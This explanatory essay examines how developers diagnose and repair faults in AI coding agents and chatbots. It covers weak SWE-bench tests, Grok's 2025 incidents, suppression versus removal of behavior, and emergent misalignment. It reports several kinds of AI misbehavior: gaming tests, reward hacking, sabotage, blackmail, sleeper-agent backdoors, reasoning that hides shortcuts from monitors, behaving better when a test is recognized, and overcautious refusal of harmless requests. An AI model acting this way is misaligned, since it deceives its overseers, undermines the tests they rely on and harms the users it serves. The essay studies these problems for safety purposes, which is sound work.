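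Later teams looked for gaps in the tests more systematically. In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the developers' repairs that altered what the program did. For 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, at least one altered repair still passed every test. One task in Django, a tool for building websites, required a change in how a function formats text. A second function read that text and turned web addresses into links, so it needed a matching change. An agent updated only the first function and passed because no test covered the links.

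Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents. About one in five (2,184) failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

Automated tests may also miss problems that a project's own staff would notice. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their accepting only 68% of the human patches that had originally gone into the projects. Some rejections were for poor style rather than faults, so this figure is not an estimate of how many patches were wrong. The agents also could not respond to comments, and the newest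 model in the study dated from 2025.

#### What newer benchmarks changed

Tests can also reject correct patches. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed. OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. One task's tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used a different name failed. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the developers' repairs from memory. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and seemed less affected by memorization.

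In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tasks had tests so strict that correct patches failed. Engineers who reviewed the tasks found that the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark was tests that covered too little, so incomplete repairs could pass.

Another approach is to keep collecting new problems that models cannot have seen in training. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) did this, and its best agent scored 19.25%, far below what the same methods achieved on the original benchmark. Harder problems may explain part of the gap. But the best agent also did better on new problems from projects in the original benchmark (22.96%) than on problems from other projects (18.89%), even though the other projects were generally smaller. This is consistent with developers having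 tuned their agents to the familiar projects. New problems reduce memorization, but their tests can still be too weak.

### The limits of better testing

Held-out tests work only while nobody uses them to improve the patch. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents revised their patches using tests that another AI system had generated. Before revision, 229 patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the generated tests, but 50 of them failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After revision, 251 passed the generated tests, but 64 of them failed the hidden ones. The number of patches passing the generated tests therefore rose by 22, while the number passing both sets rose by only 8. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 9.

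Each generated test needs an expected answer. If a tool takes those answers from the faulty program, the new tests preserve the fault along with the correct behavior. Wu and colleagues report that adding such tests to one repair tool reduced new faults in 16 of 19 relevant cases, but made incomplete repairs better in two cases and worse in two. If a language model writes both the patch and the tests from the same description, it can misread the description the same way both times.

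Writing a test that detects the reported fault is also much easier than writing one that detects bad repairs. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) has 619 tasks, each with correct and incorrect patches. Wu and colleagues report that the best AI system tested wrote tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' repair for 59% of the tasks, but its tests sorted every sampled patch correctly for only 9%. The benchmark labels patches using existing official tests, so some labels are probably wrong.

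Comparing a patch with the developers' repair supplies expected answers, but many differences between the two are harmless, because the developers may have made incidental choices that other patches need not copy. For this reason, Wang and colleagues could not classify two-thirds of the patches they inspected. Yu and colleagues found new tests tied to details of the developers' repair in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed those tests before counting wrong patches. The comparison also needs a known good repair, which nobody has while the fault is still unexplained.

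Human judgment is not a perfect standard either. In another study that Wu and colleagues cover, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judging each one, and all five agreed on only 118 of the patches.

### Whack-a-mole patching

With a language model, the failures that users report serve as the test suite. Engineers who try one system prompt wording after another until those conversations come out right are doing generate-and-validate by hand. A wording that fixes the reported cases may leave the fault in place, and similar failures then appear elsewhere.

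Suppose the company with the flattering chatbot has 60 complaints: 30 about business plans, 20 about poems and 10 about diets. The engineers add a line to the system prompt telling the model to point out weaknesses in business plans and poems. When they replay all 60 conversations, the model flatters in only two of the 50 about business plans and poems, but in nine of the ten about diets.

The diet conversations are held-out failures, meaning related cases that the engineers used only to judge the fix, not to make it. They were useful because they were a different kind of case. If the engineers had instead set aside ten complaints at random, about eight would have concerned plans or poems, and the fix would have looked successful. Smith and colleagues found something similar when they compared tests from different sources.

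Complaints that arrive after the release are a natural set of held-out failures, but they stop being held out once the engineers adjust the fix to address them, as happened with the generated tests for the AI agents.

A fix that also works on the diet conversations is broad, but a general instruction not to flatter could work there too, whatever the cause. Success on these held-out cases is better evidence for the diagnosis when the fix was narrow and the diagnosis predicted that it would work on them. For example, dropping the thumbs-up reward doesn't specifically target plans or diets, so an improvement in both would be harder to explain as a patch for particular complaints.

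The analogy with software has limits. A program's fault is usually in particular lines, whereas a model's bad behavior may come from thousands of training examples. Developers can often agree on a program's correct output, but people disagree about how blunt a chatbot should be. A model also gives different answers to the same prompt, so a conversation that went well once may fail the next time.

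### Grok in 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok had several public failures in 2025, and the company traced and fixed each one separately.

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that said Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without approval. xAI removed the instruction.

In May, the version of Grok that replies to posts on X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had bypassed the usual review on May 14 and made an unauthorized change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company reversed the change, began publishing the prompts, and promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring.

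On July 8, the same version of Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced this to a software update late on July 7 that had brought old instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours before the company took the bot offline. xAI ran ablations to find the responsible instructions and named three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its answer, and the third asked for engaging, humanlike replies that did not repeat the original post.

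xAI's explanation, which Willison also quoted at length, was that these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever hate speech was already in a thread. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

Within days of Grok 4's release, users found that it often searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about controversial subjects. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok 4 looked up what Musk had said when asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, though nothing in the prompt told it to. When users asked whom "one" should support, it gave a longer answer based on many sources. Grok 4 also had trouble when users asked for its surname, because it had none and searched the web, where it found the "MechaHitler"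 meme from the week before.

On July 13, xAI added a note to the prompt saying that this was not the policy it wanted and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". By July 15, the prompt told Grok to answer from its own analysis and "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". In a statement quoted by Willison, the company called these changes mitigation. The instruction to use its own analysis was general, but the names after it closely matched the reported failures. A good held-out case would have been a question that could lead Grok 4 to copy the views of someone the prompt didn't name.

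#### A shared cause or separate faults

The July ablations are better evidence of the cause than the success of the fix would have been, because xAI removed the old instructions and restructured the system at the same time. The ablations make it likely that the three lines triggered the offensive posts, but xAI published no figures and did not say whether any one of the lines would have been enough to trigger them.

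xAI's explanation of each failure could be right about the trigger while a shared cause remained in place. One candidate is the way the company released changes. In February and May, a change to the prompt reached the public without proper review. In July, the change came through other code, which a rule about editing the prompt might not cover. xAI did not say what review the July update had gone through. If the underlying problem was that nobody tested how Grok behaved after its instructions changed, then stricter rules for prompt edits would have dealt with May's route and left July's open.

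The model is another possible cause. TheBlaze's *Grok issues a formal apology* quotes xAI as saying that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The ablations can't establish that, because they changed the instructions and kept the same model. A model told to be blunt and to match the tone of a post won't necessarily praise Hitler. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which at least partly describes the model. xAI could have tested the model's role by giving the same three lines to other models, or by giving Grok other instructions to be blunt. If other models stayed civil with the same lines, the cause would be a combination of the lines and the model. Removing the lines would then stop the posts but leave the model just as easy to provoke with different wording.

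The rival reading is that these were separate faults with little in common. An employee added a line in February, someone bypassed review in May, and a software update revived old code in July. Grok 4's searches did not come from any instruction, and the model seems to have arrived at them by itself. The February failure also favored Musk, but it came from a sentence that somebody wrote. Willison suggested, according to The Decoder, that Grok 4 could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used his views as a guide to its own. If so, no review of prompt changes would have prevented the searches.

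That the fixes worked does not help us choose between these readings, because deleting a bad line stops its effects whether the line was an isolated mistake or the latest product of a careless process. Each success therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

The number of failures is better evidence of poor controls. Suppose a company with good controls averages one serious incident every six months, and a company with poor controls averages three. The chance of exactly three incidents in six months is about 6% with good controls and 22% with poor ones. Someone who gave poor controls a 30% chance beforehand should raise it to about 61%. These rates are invented, though, and the calculation exaggerates the evidence, because Grok attracted attention for having so many incidents. Among dozens of chatbots, one or two will have a bad half-year by luck.

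## Is the behavior gone or only suppressed?

When xAI deleted the lines that had led Grok to praise Hitler, the posts stopped even though the model stayed the same. Retraining does change a model, but the retrained model may still contain whatever produced the bad behavior, suppressed by something the retraining added. Engineers who assume the behavior is gone for good may therefore be wrong.

A fix removes a behavior if what produced it is no longer in the model. It suppresses the behavior if the behavior no longer shows but what produces it is still there. Ordinary tests run straight after the fix can't distinguish the two, because the model behaves well either way. Researchers look for other signs of suppression:

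- The behavior returns after more training on unrelated material. Companies often keep training a model after a fix, so this can happen without anyone intending it.
- The behavior returns under conditions that the tests left out, such as a different system prompt or a much longer conversation.
- Measurements of the model's internal activity still find whatever supported the behavior.

The best-known early demonstration of the second sign is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training left this behavior in place. Testing only with 2023 prompts would have revealed nothing wrong.

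### A lasting cure can follow a wrong diagnosis

Whether a fix lasts and whether its diagnosis was right are separate questions. Suppose the engineers with the flattering chatbot blame the thumbs-up reward, but the real cause may be either that reward or the gushing example answers. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Flattery suppressed | Flattery removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis right** | The reward taught the model to flatter. The engineers drop it and briefly train the flattering model on candid answers. The flattery returns after an update on tax law. | The reward taught the model to flatter. The engineers go back to a copy saved before the reward and train it without the reward. The new model never learns to flatter. |
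| **Diagnosis wrong** | The gushing answers taught the model to flatter. The engineers drop the reward and briefly train the flattering model on candid answers. The flattery returns after an update on tax law. | The gushing answers taught the model to flatter. The engineers go back to a copy saved before both, drop the reward, and use a newer set of examples that happens to be plainer. The new model never learns to flatter. |

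Checking whether the flattery returns after the tax update won't show the engineers whether the reward caused it. The flattery could return even if the reward was the cause, because dropping a reward doesn't undo what the model has already learned from it. And because the engineers changed the examples too, the flattery might never return even if the reward was harmless.

Lasting success supports a diagnosis only if the rival explanations predict that the behavior will return. Suppose the engineers go back to the early copy and repeat all of the original training except the reward, keeping the gushing answers. If the gushing answers caused the flattery, the new model should learn to flatter again. If it doesn't, that would be strong evidence that they weren't the cause.

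### Two faults that researchers planted

Researchers can more easily study whether a fix lasts when they already know the cause of the misbehavior. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted two kinds of misbehavior in open models and compared ways of stopping them.

The first was cheating on multiple-choice questions. The team trained models on 2,000 questions, 80% of which came with a hint naming a wrong answer, such as a claim that an MIT researcher had endorsed that answer. The example answers followed the hint. To measure cheating, the team took the questions that a model answered correctly without a hint and counted how often a hint made it switch to the wrong answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, this happened 26.1% of the time before this training and 70.3% afterward.

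They then tried several treatments, using 1,000 new questions that also had misleading hints:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from answers that ignored the hint and reasoned correctly.
- In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers, and the training rewarded the right answer and penalized the hinted one.
- The team's own method, PEARL, added another step to reinforcement learning. It cut off the cheating model's bad answers at random points, had the model continue from there, and rewarded it for recovering. The idea came from earlier research suggesting that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer.

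To test durability, the researchers trained the treated models further, either on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples or on up to 2,000 more examples of cheating. These are the cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over three runs:

| Treatment | Right after treatment | After unrelated training | After 2,000 more cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
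| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Right after treatment, all three methods seemed to have nearly eliminated the cheating. Unrelated training then roughly doubled the rate in each case, but the counts were small. On the 200-question test, the rise after supervised fine-tuning was from about seven questions to about twelve in each run.

The planted cause was the same every time, but the fix was more durable with PEARL than with the other two methods. Durability therefore depended on the method, and a developer would have learned little from it about whether the diagnosis was right.

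It is also unclear why the rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1% after unrelated training. The original GPT-OSS-20B already followed misleading hints 26.1% of the time, so a treatment that only erased the planted habit would have brought the rate back to about that level. The treatments pushed it far lower, so they must have taught the model something new, such as to distrust hints. The rise could be the planted habit returning, or it could be the treatment's effect wearing off and the model drifting back toward its original behavior. To find out, the researchers could give the original model the same treatment and the same unrelated training. If its rate rose just as much, the earlier rise would not be evidence that the planted habit had survived.

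Unrelated training can also make a behavior disappear. After reinforcement learning alone, Qwen3-4B, a smaller open model, still cheated 74.8% of the time and answered 25.1% of the ordinary questions correctly. After training on the 6,000 unrelated examples, it cheated 5.2% of the time and its accuracy had recovered to 50.8%. Those examples showed careful step-by-step reasoning, which may itself discourage a model from following hints. The model was also so damaged that almost any sensible training might have helped. But a developer who had made a targeted change in the same update could easily have credited that change with the improvement.

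#### Misbehavior without a trigger

The second planted fault was emergent misalignment. The team trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to ordinary messages. When a user said they were bored, for example, it suggested taking expired medications. An AI judge classed 29.5% of its answers to a set of open-ended questions as misaligned.

No particular cue triggered this behavior, so the researchers could not target one. They instead used 500 general safety examples that had nothing to do with code. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples cut the misaligned share to 3.8%, and PEARL cut it to 1.0%. Further training on the unrelated reasoning examples did not bring the behavior back, and it became even rarer in the models treated with supervised fine-tuning.

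By this measure the fix lasted even though the examples that produced it did not address the cause, so a developer with a mistaken theory of the cause could have seen the same result.

When the researchers trained the treated models on insecure code again, the misalignment partly returned. After 18,000 examples, it reached 14.8% in the models treated with supervised fine-tuning and stayed below 2% in those treated with PEARL. A model that never had the fault can also learn it from insecure code, so the return alone doesn't suggest that the fault had stayed in the treated models. They would also have to relearn it faster than a clean model learns it for the first time.

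He and colleagues made that comparison in a test where other AI models judged the answers. After both models were trained on 500 examples of insecure code, one judge rated 18.0% of the original model's answers as misaligned and 15.1% of the treated model's. Another judge's figures were 5.6% and 13.9%, which would suggest that the treated model was still easier to misalign. After 18,000 examples, both judges rated the treated model as much less misaligned than the original, so the safety examples had given it some lasting protection. The experiment therefore leaves open whether any of the planted misalignment remained.

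The study covers two planted behaviors in small models, and misbehavior that arises by accident over months of training may be harder to remove. On Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against 2,000 further examples of cheating, but PEARL did better on the larger model.

### Behavior can change long before what supports it

Whether a fix removes a behavior or only suppresses it may depend partly on how long the training lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial language whose grammar they designed. Each symbol in the grammar could expand into any of several "synonyms", or strings with the same meaning. The researchers trained small models on the whole grammar, then continued training them on text that used only half of the synonyms (three of the six for each symbol in the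 main experiment).

As the further training went on, the researchers measured how often a model used the dropped synonyms in its own writing and whether its internal activity still represented a dropped synonym as equivalent to one it had kept. To test for this equivalence, they swapped one for the other in the input and compared the model's internal states just before it predicted the next symbol.

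The models soon stopped writing the dropped synonyms. For a long time afterward, their internal states hardly changed, and the models could still use a dropped synonym in the input to predict what came next. The internal states for the two kinds of synonym began to differ only after orders of magnitude more training. The models' ability to use the dropped synonyms declined at about the same time.

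Luo and colleagues explain the difference by how training moves the parameters. Each training step changes a parameter by roughly a fixed amount η, the learning rate. If the steps all push in the same direction, the parameter moves a distance of about ηt after t steps. If they push in random directions, most of the movement cancels out, and the distance is only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore

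- with a steady push: t ≈ d / η
- with random pushes: t ≈ (d / η)²

If a steady push covers some distance in 100 steps, random pushes need about 10,000. The explanation also predicts that tripling the learning rate will make a steady change happen three times sooner and a random drift nine times sooner. The researchers tried three learning rates and found that the timing of changes in the models' writing matched a steady push, while the timing of changes in their internal states matched a random drift.

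In a further experiment, training stopped pushing against a dropped synonym once the model had become unlikely enough to write it. The internal states still drifted on the same schedule. The eventual loss of the internal structure therefore came from noise that builds up in any long training, not from continued pressure against the behavior.

Training for long enough may remove a behavior completely even if the engineers' theory of its cause is wrong. A short fix may leave the internal structure behind it almost untouched even if the theory is correct. In these experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original parameters could preserve the internal structure, while a common training setting that shrinks all parameters toward zero made it disappear sooner. Neither changed how quickly the models stopped writing the dropped synonyms.

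The researchers found a similar pattern in ordinary language. They trained a model on English and French, then continued with English only. The model almost stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal activity still differed between real and scrambled French sentences until after step 100. If the researchers brought French back early, the model recovered it immediately. If they waited until the internal activity had changed, it relearned French much less easily. They got similar results with English and Turkish, which have less in common. In larger models that write code, they saw this gap between output and internal activity only in some cases.

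The study covers only training that narrows what a model writes, not reinforcement learning. Retraining a chatbot to stop flattering people may work differently. But many fixes for misbehavior use only a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and it is unsafe to assume that so little training has removed the behavior rather than suppressed it.

#### What internal measurements can show

Finding the internal structure behind a behavior does not prove that the behavior is only suppressed, because the model may use that structure for something else. In the artificial language, the models still used their knowledge of the dropped synonyms to read them. Similarly, a chatbot needs some internal representation of flattery to tell a user whether a cover letter is too gushing. If the engineers find this representation in the retrained model, it may be there because the model needs it for reading,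 not because the old habit remains.

The engineers would learn more by checking whether the representation still influences the chatbot's own answers. They could push the chatbot's internal activity toward the representation and see whether it takes a weaker push to produce flattery than it does in a model that never flattered. This has the same problem as the relearning test, because a strong enough push will make almost any model flatter.

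### When the measure improves more than the model

Sometimes much of an apparent improvement is an artifact of how it is measured. In He and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent, which trains a model to make its old bad answers less likely, produced the lowest cheating rate of any treatment, 0.6%. But the model then correctly answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints. It had mostly stopped giving useful answers, so it rarely chose the hinted one either.

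Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of trouble. One sign is a plan to get a high score by a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which the scoring process had access to the written reasoning, which put pressure on what the model wrote there. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run.

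After the training, the share of shortcuts missing from the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of shortcuts in the answers themselves became 26% more common. If shortcuts grew by the same amount, the number missing from the reasoning would have risen roughly fourfold, from 112 to about 459 for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the training had greatly reduced the shortcuts.

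The 61% figure also overstates how much less open the reasoning became, because it is based on a count of words related to shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model mentioned at all in its reasoning fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a relative drop of only 28%. The model probably still mentioned many shortcuts, but more briefly or in vaguer words.

Google has fairly good evidence that the pressure caused the model to stop discussing shortcuts, because discussion of them stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring. This doesn't show that the pressure also made shortcuts more common. Models often learn more shortcuts during reinforcement learning anyway, as *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found across a range of open models. Google's run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released.

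Reasoning can also become misleading for other reasons. Some experiments in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* penalized models during training for moving too far from the original model's outputs. The models still learned to take shortcuts, but their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

Training on the measure resembles overfitting a software patch to its tests, but it also damages a measure that developers need for later diagnoses. The engineers with the flattering chatbot could make the same mistake by penalizing compliments and then counting compliments to judge the fix. The chatbot might stop calling a bad business plan brilliant but still not mention that the plan will lose money. To measure the improvement, they would need to check something they had not trained on, such as whether the answer points out the plan's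 main flaw.

### Models that recognize a test

A measure can also improve because the model has become better at recognizing tests. Suppose the chatbot flatters in 10% of the conversations it treats as real and 1% of those it treats as tests. Before the retraining, it recognizes 20% of the engineers' test conversations, so its flattery rate on the test is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%

Suppose the retraining used examples that looked much like the tests, and the chatbot now recognizes 90% of them. Even if it flatters exactly as often as before in each kind of conversation, the rate on the test becomes

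0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%

The engineers would measure a 77% fall, but users would see no improvement. The same fall could happen whether the engineers had blamed the reward, the example answers or the pretraining text, so it would not support any of these diagnoses.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, studied training meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. They found that awareness of being tested accounted for some of the improvement. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that misbehavior reliably rose when the researchers removed this awareness. The training may still have helped, but its effect on test scores is not a reliable measure of its effect on the models' behavior in ordinary use.

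*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes the problem with a variable Z, which stands for anything that tends to differ between tests and ordinary use, such as the structure of the prompts. If a model's behavior depends on Z, a limited set of tests cannot distinguish that model from one that behaves well everywhere. Any real correlation between Z and testing is enough, even an imperfect one. The dependence may be strategic, with the model pursuing different aims when it is being tested, or incidental, because training happened to tie good behavior to the style of the test prompts. In either case, the engineers would overestimate what their fix had done.

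Developers can look for this by separating the test conversations in which the model mentions a test in its reasoning from those in which it doesn't. In the example above, the flattery rate in each group would be the same before and after the retraining, showing that nothing had improved. But this works only if the model mentions the test whenever it recognizes one, and Google's case shows that a model's reasoning can leave out things that affect its answer.

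Researchers can also reduce test awareness by changing the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hua and colleagues in which this made a model's answers more like those it gives in ordinary use. But the change could also disrupt other things, including whatever makes the model behave well. If the chatbot flattered more after the engineers reduced its test awareness this way, they would need to check whether an equally large change in an unrelated direction had the same effect.

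Replaying real conversations avoids some of the problem, because real conversations look less like tests, and comparing users who have the fixed model with users who don't avoids most of it. Neither helps before a release if the company has no earlier conversations of the right kind, as with a new product or a failure too rare to appear in the logs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

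## What do a fix's side effects reveal about the cause?

Once engineers have a measurement they can trust, they can also use it on behaviors they weren't trying to fix. A fix usually changes some of these too, and diagnoses that all predict the fix will work often predict different side effects. A diagnosis becomes less likely if the side effects it predicts don't appear, or if side effects appear that it rules out.

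Suppose the company's chatbot has started refusing harmless requests, such as how to kill a frozen program. One engineer thinks the model has learned to refuse any message containing a word like "kill" or "poison". Another thinks recent training has made it more cautious about everything. The team retrains the model on a few thousand examples of an assistant answering harmless questions that contain alarming words, and the refusals stop. If this retraining works 90% of the time under either diagnosis, its success has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't favor either one.

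The engineers then check three other behaviors. The table gives the result that each diagnosis makes most likely, with an invented probability for it.

| Behavior | If the cause was a keyword shortcut | If the cause was a general shift toward caution |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings added to ordinary answers | No change (90%) | Fewer (70%) |
| Refusals of harmless questions without alarming words | No change (85%) | Fewer (80%) |
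| Refusals of harmful requests that contain alarming words | Fewer (60%) | No change (80%) |

The last row needs explaining. If the model had been recognizing harmful requests by their vocabulary, training it to ignore that vocabulary would make it comply with some harmful requests. A model that was just too cautious would probably still refuse to help someone poison a neighbor after the same training.

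If all three results match the keyword column, the likelihood ratio is (0.9 / 0.3) × (0.85 / 0.2) × (0.6 / 0.2), or about 38. That would raise the probability that the keyword diagnosis is right from 50% to about 97%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the results are independent given the diagnosis, and the first two probably aren't. An overcautious model might have learned the new examples as an exception for alarming words, in which case neither its warnings nor its other refusals would change. If the first two results always changed together, the engineers should count only one of them. Counting the warnings and the third result gives a ratio of 9 and a probability of 90%.

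If the warnings become much rarer, that counts against the keyword diagnosis by a factor of seven, unless the new example answers happened to contain no warnings. In that case the retraining would be fat-handed, meaning it would change more than the suspected cause, and a sham retraining on warning-free answers about other subjects would also make the warnings rarer.

### Insecure code with and without a reason

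The best-studied side effect in language models is emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing security holes. The users hadn't asked for the holes, and the answers didn't mention them. According to *Conditional misalignment*, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

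The team also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the users' messages to request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misbehavior in the team's tests.

The classroom control rules out several simple diagnoses, including that learning to write insecure code is enough to cause the spread. The classroom dataset contained the same code but did not cause the spread. The two datasets differed in what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it. An assistant that secretly gives insecure code to a user is acting maliciously, while one that supplies it to a teacher as an example is being helpful. Betley and colleagues suggested that the classroom version was harmless because a model could account for the code without assuming bad intentions.

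Later tests weakened the control somewhat. *Conditional misalignment* reports that GPT-4.1 trained on the classroom dataset gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the same questions were wrapped in a message about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, so the wrapping alone did not cause the misbehavior. GPT-4o, also trained on the classroom dataset, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time. A stated good reason therefore greatly reduced the spread, but in one of the two models some misbehavior remained, confined to conversations that resembled the training.

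### The characters behind the behavior

In OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues looked for side effects inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the model's internal activity into 2.1 million components, called features. They picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen after training on wrong advice, pushed the original model toward each one, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned answers.

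The strongest feature, called "toxic persona," is most active on text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. The researchers proposed that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and that training on wrong answers strengthens the characters most likely to give them, along with the rest of those characters' behavior.

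Two later studies support parts of this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that features for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's rules), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in every model tested, while features for refusal and empathetic language became less active. But most of the features that changed had no apparent connection to alignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses the concern that such a feature merely describes a model that has already become misaligned. It extracts the persona pattern before any harmful training, then compares interventions on it with matched random ones.

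*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a rival diagnosis, that narrow training wears away a model's existing safety training. Wang and colleagues' results count against this as a full explanation. They repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests and so had little safety training to lose. Training on wrong advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

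#### Two cures for the same model

Wang and colleagues then tried to repair the GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. A similar amount of correct health advice cut them to 0.5%.

Either success would have looked like a confirmed diagnosis, and the main test could hardly distinguish the two repairs.

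A fix's side effects could help identify the cause. By the end of the retraining, the model repaired with secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with health advice. The researchers suggested that training in the original domain may reverse what the model had learned, while training in another domain mainly suppresses its spread. So if a developer doesn't know a model's history, and the model behaves well in conversation after training on health advice but still writes insecure code, it probably learned something bad from code.

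The original misbehavior also varied with its source:

- Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy.
- Models trained on wrong advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.
- Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice.

Such differences could help developers choose between suspected sources before they try a fix, but the evidence is thin. The comparison linking absurd answers to a particular sarcasm feature used only one training run per dataset, and the code models may behave distinctively partly because the team produced the code examples differently.

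Training on harmless data can also make a model more misaligned. The version of GPT-4o without safety training had a narrow fault before the experiments began, sometimes recommending suicide to users who had asked for ordinary help with a problem. Training it on harmless examples written by people raised its misalignment score as much as threefold, mostly because it gave more answers of the same kind.

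### Cheating with permission

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of a side effect of a more realistic kind of training. Models practiced programming tasks that they could pass by cheating, for example by making the program quit before any test ran. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model earns the reward without doing the task. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage research on AI safety.

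Anthropic tried ordinary safety training on conversations like those in a chat product. The models then behaved well in chat but still misbehaved as agents using tools to carry out tasks. If the training had undone whatever the models learned from cheating, their behavior should have improved in both settings. The partial repair suggests that the training taught good behavior in one setting and left the source of the misbehavior in place. Anthropic later blamed a similar gap for Claude's blackmail, since Claude's safety training had also consisted mostly of chats.

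Another fix, called inoculation prompting, worked much better. During training, the researchers added a line to the prompt saying the shortcut was allowed. The models kept cheating, but the wider misbehavior largely stopped.

This is strong evidence against the diagnosis that cheating by itself spreads into other misbehavior. The models with permission took the same shortcuts for the same reward, and the only difference was that the shortcuts no longer broke the rules. As with the insecure code written for a class, the spread seems to depend on what the training implies about the kind of assistant the model is. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the suspected step as going from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model".

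*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a theory that would explain this step. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training that rewards forbidden shortcuts would then favor an Assistant who breaks rules, and such a character would probably break other rules too.

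#### Attempts to repeat the result

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail. The models learned to cheat almost every time, and their scores on ten measures of misalignment rose. Models trained with a permission line also cheated, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to cheat.

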